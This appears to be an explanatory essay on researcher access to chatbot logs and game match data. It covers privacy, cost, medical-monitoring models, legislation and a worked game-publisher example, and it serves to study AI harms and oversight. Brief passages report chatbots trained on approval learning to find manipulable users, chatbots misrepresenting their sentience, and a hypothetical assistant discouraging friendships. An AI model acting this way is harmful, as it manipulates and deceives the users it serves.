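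Supporters can reply that many research questions need only counts over large groups, which expose very little. This is a better reply than saying that chats already leak. Bekos and colleagues did find chatbot services sending conversation titles to advertising and analytics companies, for example. But those leaks should be stopped, and they don't make it harmless to let someone else read the chats.

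The objection that users never agreed to this use applies even when researchers see only totals, because a person or program has to read each conversation to produce them. Notifying users and getting independent ethics review would address most of this objection in that case, but not when researchers want to read a person's whole history.

Data on what influences people could also help someone build more persuasive AI. Even aggregate findings carry this risk. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages are associated with longer conversations. They published this as a warning, but a company trying to increase engagement could treat it as advice. Raw logs carry the further risk that someone will train a model on them directly. In the experiments with simulated users, chatbots trained on approval learned to identify the few users they could manipulate.

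The companies best placed to build manipulative AI already have the logs, so letting academics study them in a secure room would give those companies nothing new and might expose what they were doing. This argument doesn't support releasing the logs openly, which would also give them to scammers and every smaller developer.

Open release could also make other models more capable. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent about $300 training a model called Vicuna on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. In a rough test with GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna reached roughly 90 percent of ChatGPT's performance. Nicholas mistakenly writes that the comparison was with GPT-4. Logs of a chatbot's answers are clearly useful for imitating it, so companies have good reason to treat them as trade secrets.

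Aggregate answers give away less, but they could still help competitors. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, point out that figures on use by industry or region could reveal gaps in the market. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor respond to this objection by arguing that the AI market is too concentrated, so consumers would gain from stronger competition even if individual companies didn't. Their argument is a good reason to require disclosure by law, but it doesn't give companies an incentive to disclose voluntarily.

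Cost is an obstacle for raw and aggregate data alike. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to publish regular reports on how often each kind of harm occurs, and argue that this requires only a small sample of conversations. Whether that's true depends on how rare the harm is. To estimate its rate to within a fifth of the true value, with 95 percent confidence, a company needs about

96 / p

randomly chosen conversations, where p is the rate. For a problem in one conversation out of 100, that is about 9,600 conversations. For a problem in one out of 10,000, it is 960,000. AI can do most of the sorting, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an expert would still have to decide whether, say, medical advice was wrong.

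Staff time seems to cost more than computing. At the price Anthropic gave for its tool in 2024, one pass over the pilot's roughly 750,000 conversations would cost around $370. The real runs included many more questions and would have cost more, but staff also had to review the questions and results by hand.

Researchers object that studies depending on a company's goodwill may present it too favorably. This objection is stronger when the company gives researchers only aggregate answers they can't check. Nicholas proposes that the company shouldn't have final approval over publication, impose nondisclosure agreements covering the findings, or stop researchers from showing the data to peer reviewers under suitable safeguards. A neutral third party, instead of the company, could choose the researchers and projects.

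Voluntary sharing also gives a biased picture of the industry, because the companies with the most to hide can decline. This is a strong objection to relying on volunteers, but it is a better argument for compulsory access than for keeping the logs closed.

### Two models from medicine

The Center for Humane Technology says medicine has already dealt with a similar problem. UK Biobank follows the health of half a million people who opted in, and approved researchers from anywhere in the world can study the data. Participants gave broad consent to health research, so they don't have to approve each new project.

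A chatbot version of UK Biobank would recruit people willing to share their full chat histories for years and regularly ask them about things like loneliness and whether the chatbot's advice had worked out. It could show how someone's relationship with a chatbot changes and whether the person is glad of it. It would be a poor way to measure how common a problem is, because the volunteers might not be typical users. UK Biobank recruited only about 5.5 percent of the people it invited, and they were healthier than average.

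The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors approved drugs with the Sentinel System, in which hospitals and insurers keep their own records but convert them to a common format. A coordinating center sends each organization the same program. They run it on their own computers and return results, usually counts, which the center combines. The FDA can then check, for example, whether people taking a drug have more heart attacks than similar patients who aren't taking it, without building a central database of patient records.

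The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build something similar together, so that researchers could ask them all the same question and compare their figures more easily. The center also thinks some companies withhold data because their competitors do, and a joint system would remove that excuse.

But the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel didn't make the drugs, so they have little reason to hide a side effect. AI companies would be answering questions about their own products, so a chatbot version would need a way to check their answers. For example, an auditor could secretly mix a few hundred invented conversations with known faults into the real ones and see how many the company counted.

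Drug safety offers a closer parallel. American law requires drug makers to report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA, usually within 15 days of learning about them. Moore and colleagues want AI companies to make a comparable commitment to put anonymized records of psychological harm into secure repositories for independent researchers and public health authorities.

They also want the repositories to include borderline cases, in which someone used a chatbot in a worrying way but reported no harm. Every participant in their study saw a chatbot misrepresent its sentience or abilities. Researchers need the borderline cases to check whether heavy users who come to no harm see the same thing, because if most do, it isn't much of a warning sign.

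However, case reports can't show how common a harm is. If reports double in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, or it may have twice as many users, or newspapers may have encouraged people to come forward. Anonymizing the cases would also be hard. Moore and colleagues aren't releasing their 19 logs in full, to protect the people in them.

### Comparing five arrangements

| Arrangement | What researchers see | Who controls the questions | Privacy risk | Alignment questions it suits |
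|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Whole conversations or matches | Anyone who downloads the data | High and irreversible | What kinds of mistakes does an AI make in ordinary use? |
| Secure room | Detailed records they can't take away | Researchers propose, the room's operator approves | Moderate, depending on who gets in | How do preferences or delusions develop over months? |
| Query access | Counts and short descriptions | Researchers write them, the company reviews and runs them | Low, except for narrow groups | How often does a known behavior occur, and in what situations? |
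| Donation archive | Volunteers' full histories, sometimes with surveys | Researchers, within what donors agreed to | Moderate, including for people the donors mention | Were people glad of what the AI did? |
| Adverse-event reporting | Details of suspected harms | Whoever writes the reporting rules | High for the few people involved | What serious failures exist, and what came before them? |

Open release gives researchers the most freedom, but the data becomes outdated. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyzed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat without needing an AI company's permission. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. Researchers can use those models' failures to decide what to look for in current models, but not to estimate how often current models fail in the same ways.

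The arrangements would be more useful together. An adverse-event report might reveal a new kind of failure, such as an assistant that subtly discourages users from seeing their friends. Researchers could then use queries to count how often it happens at each company and go to a secure room to learn how it starts. Donors' survey answers could show whether the people affected had noticed.

### Proposals and responses

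In 2024, Nicholas asked AI companies to let users send their chats to vetted researchers, to report how people use their products in risky areas such as health and finance, and to try giving researchers direct access to data. Nicholas also asked lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data with users' permission but without the company's. Facebook cited privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission when it shut down the NYU project on its political advertising. The commission replied that the obligations didn't prevent such research, and said it hoped Facebook wasn't using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims."

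Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead by collecting and linking data on which industries build AI into their work, what people use it for and what goes wrong. A rise in complaints about unfair hiring would be more informative if officials could also see that most employers had started using the same AI to screen applicants. Governments could begin with voluntary requests and make them compulsory where necessary. The British statistics office can already compel businesses to answer surveys. Many people who would trust a university with their chats wouldn't trust a government with them, so it helps that most of the suggested figures are totals.

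At the time of Nicholas's report, no major AI company had publicly given outside researchers access to chat logs. Since then, Anthropic has run its pilot and separately agreed to let University of Chicago economists work with its usage data. The company writes that understanding AI's effects is "too big a job for AI companies alone," but hasn't decided how many more studies it can support.

American lawmakers have shown more interest in audits than in researcher access. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The tracker has columns for independent audits and transparency reports but none for researcher access, which suggests that few of the bills provide for it.

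An earlier version of California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, would have let qualified researchers study anonymized totals from independent audits of how chatbot operators protect children, according to a California Legislature analysis. The legislature passed the bill 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate, and sent it to the governor. The bill requires the audits and a way to report incidents to the attorney general. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a summary from September, mentions confidential audit reports and an annual public report starting in 2028, but no access for researchers.

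The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, covers independent evaluation and reporting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the act and an October Reuters report that the industry's own call for independent reviews has led to a fight over what those reviews would make public. Companies have also worked on state safety bills that would exempt some of their main products, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026).

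Privacy bills could help or hinder research. According to the privacy group EPIC, the People-First Chatbot Act would give people a right to obtain their chat logs. That would make it easier to donate the logs to researchers. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026) would ban the sale or sharing of children's personal information. Without an exception for research, such a ban could prevent researchers from studying the records of children, the users people worry about most.

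### A publisher with ten years of matches

Suppose a university team asks a game publisher for ten years of match data from a five-on-five combat game. The researchers want to learn what makes strangers cooperate, and later test whether an AI can be a good teammate.

Researchers should ask for every match played by, say, 20,000 randomly chosen players rather than a random tenth of all matches. If two people met once as opponents and once as teammates, a random tenth of matches has only a one in 100 chance of including both meetings. Sampling by player keeps every meeting that involved a chosen player.

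For each match, the researchers need the lineups, each player's skill rating beforehand, whether any friends joined together, the game version and the result. They also need a record of when players helped, such as by healing a teammate, and when they could have helped but didn't. The data should include matches that collapsed because somebody quit, since these may be the clearest failures of cooperation. The researchers should also ask how the matchmaking worked and when it changed, because their conclusions will depend on how close to random the team assignments were.

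None of this data shows whom people like playing with. If the game has a button for staying with the same team, the publisher should include records of who saw it and who pressed it. The researchers could also invite some players to describe their best and worst teammates. Those answers would be more useful for judging an AI teammate than its win rate.

The publisher should withhold names, payment details, IP addresses, video, and what players said or typed to each other. It should also leave out accounts it knows belong to children. Because players cooperate partly by talking, the publisher could share the number and timing of messages, and researchers could ask volunteers for the words. The publisher can round dates to the month as long as it keeps the timing within each match accurate to the second. Researchers need to know that a healer arrived three seconds after a call for help, but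 the exact date would let someone match the record to a livestream.

Ten years of one person's matches would still be unique and could identify them, so the records should be kept in a secure room. Leaving out video and joystick movements also makes the data less valuable to companies like General Intuition, which should make the publisher less worried about sharing it.

The agreement should forbid the researchers from identifying players, linking the records to other data, or taking individual records out of the room. Any simulated teammates they train should stay in the room too, since a model can memorize parts of its training data. The publisher should not be able to see survey answers, punish players for what the researchers find, or veto the conclusions. It could have 30 days to check a draft for private or confidential details. An independent panel should decide who else may enter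 the room to repeat the analysis.

Players who joined ten years ago agreed to a license but did not agree to this study. An ethics board should review the plan first. The publisher should then announce the project in the game, email former players, and give everyone time to opt out.

If the publisher refuses to open a room where the team can study the data, the team could send a program for the publisher to run and get back only totals. Those totals would be enough to test whether some players make their teams win more often than their skill predicts, as the Age of Empires study found. They would be much less useful for discovering forms of cooperation that nobody had thought to count. Either way, the publisher could use the finished paper to keep people playing longer, and no agreement about data access would prevent that.
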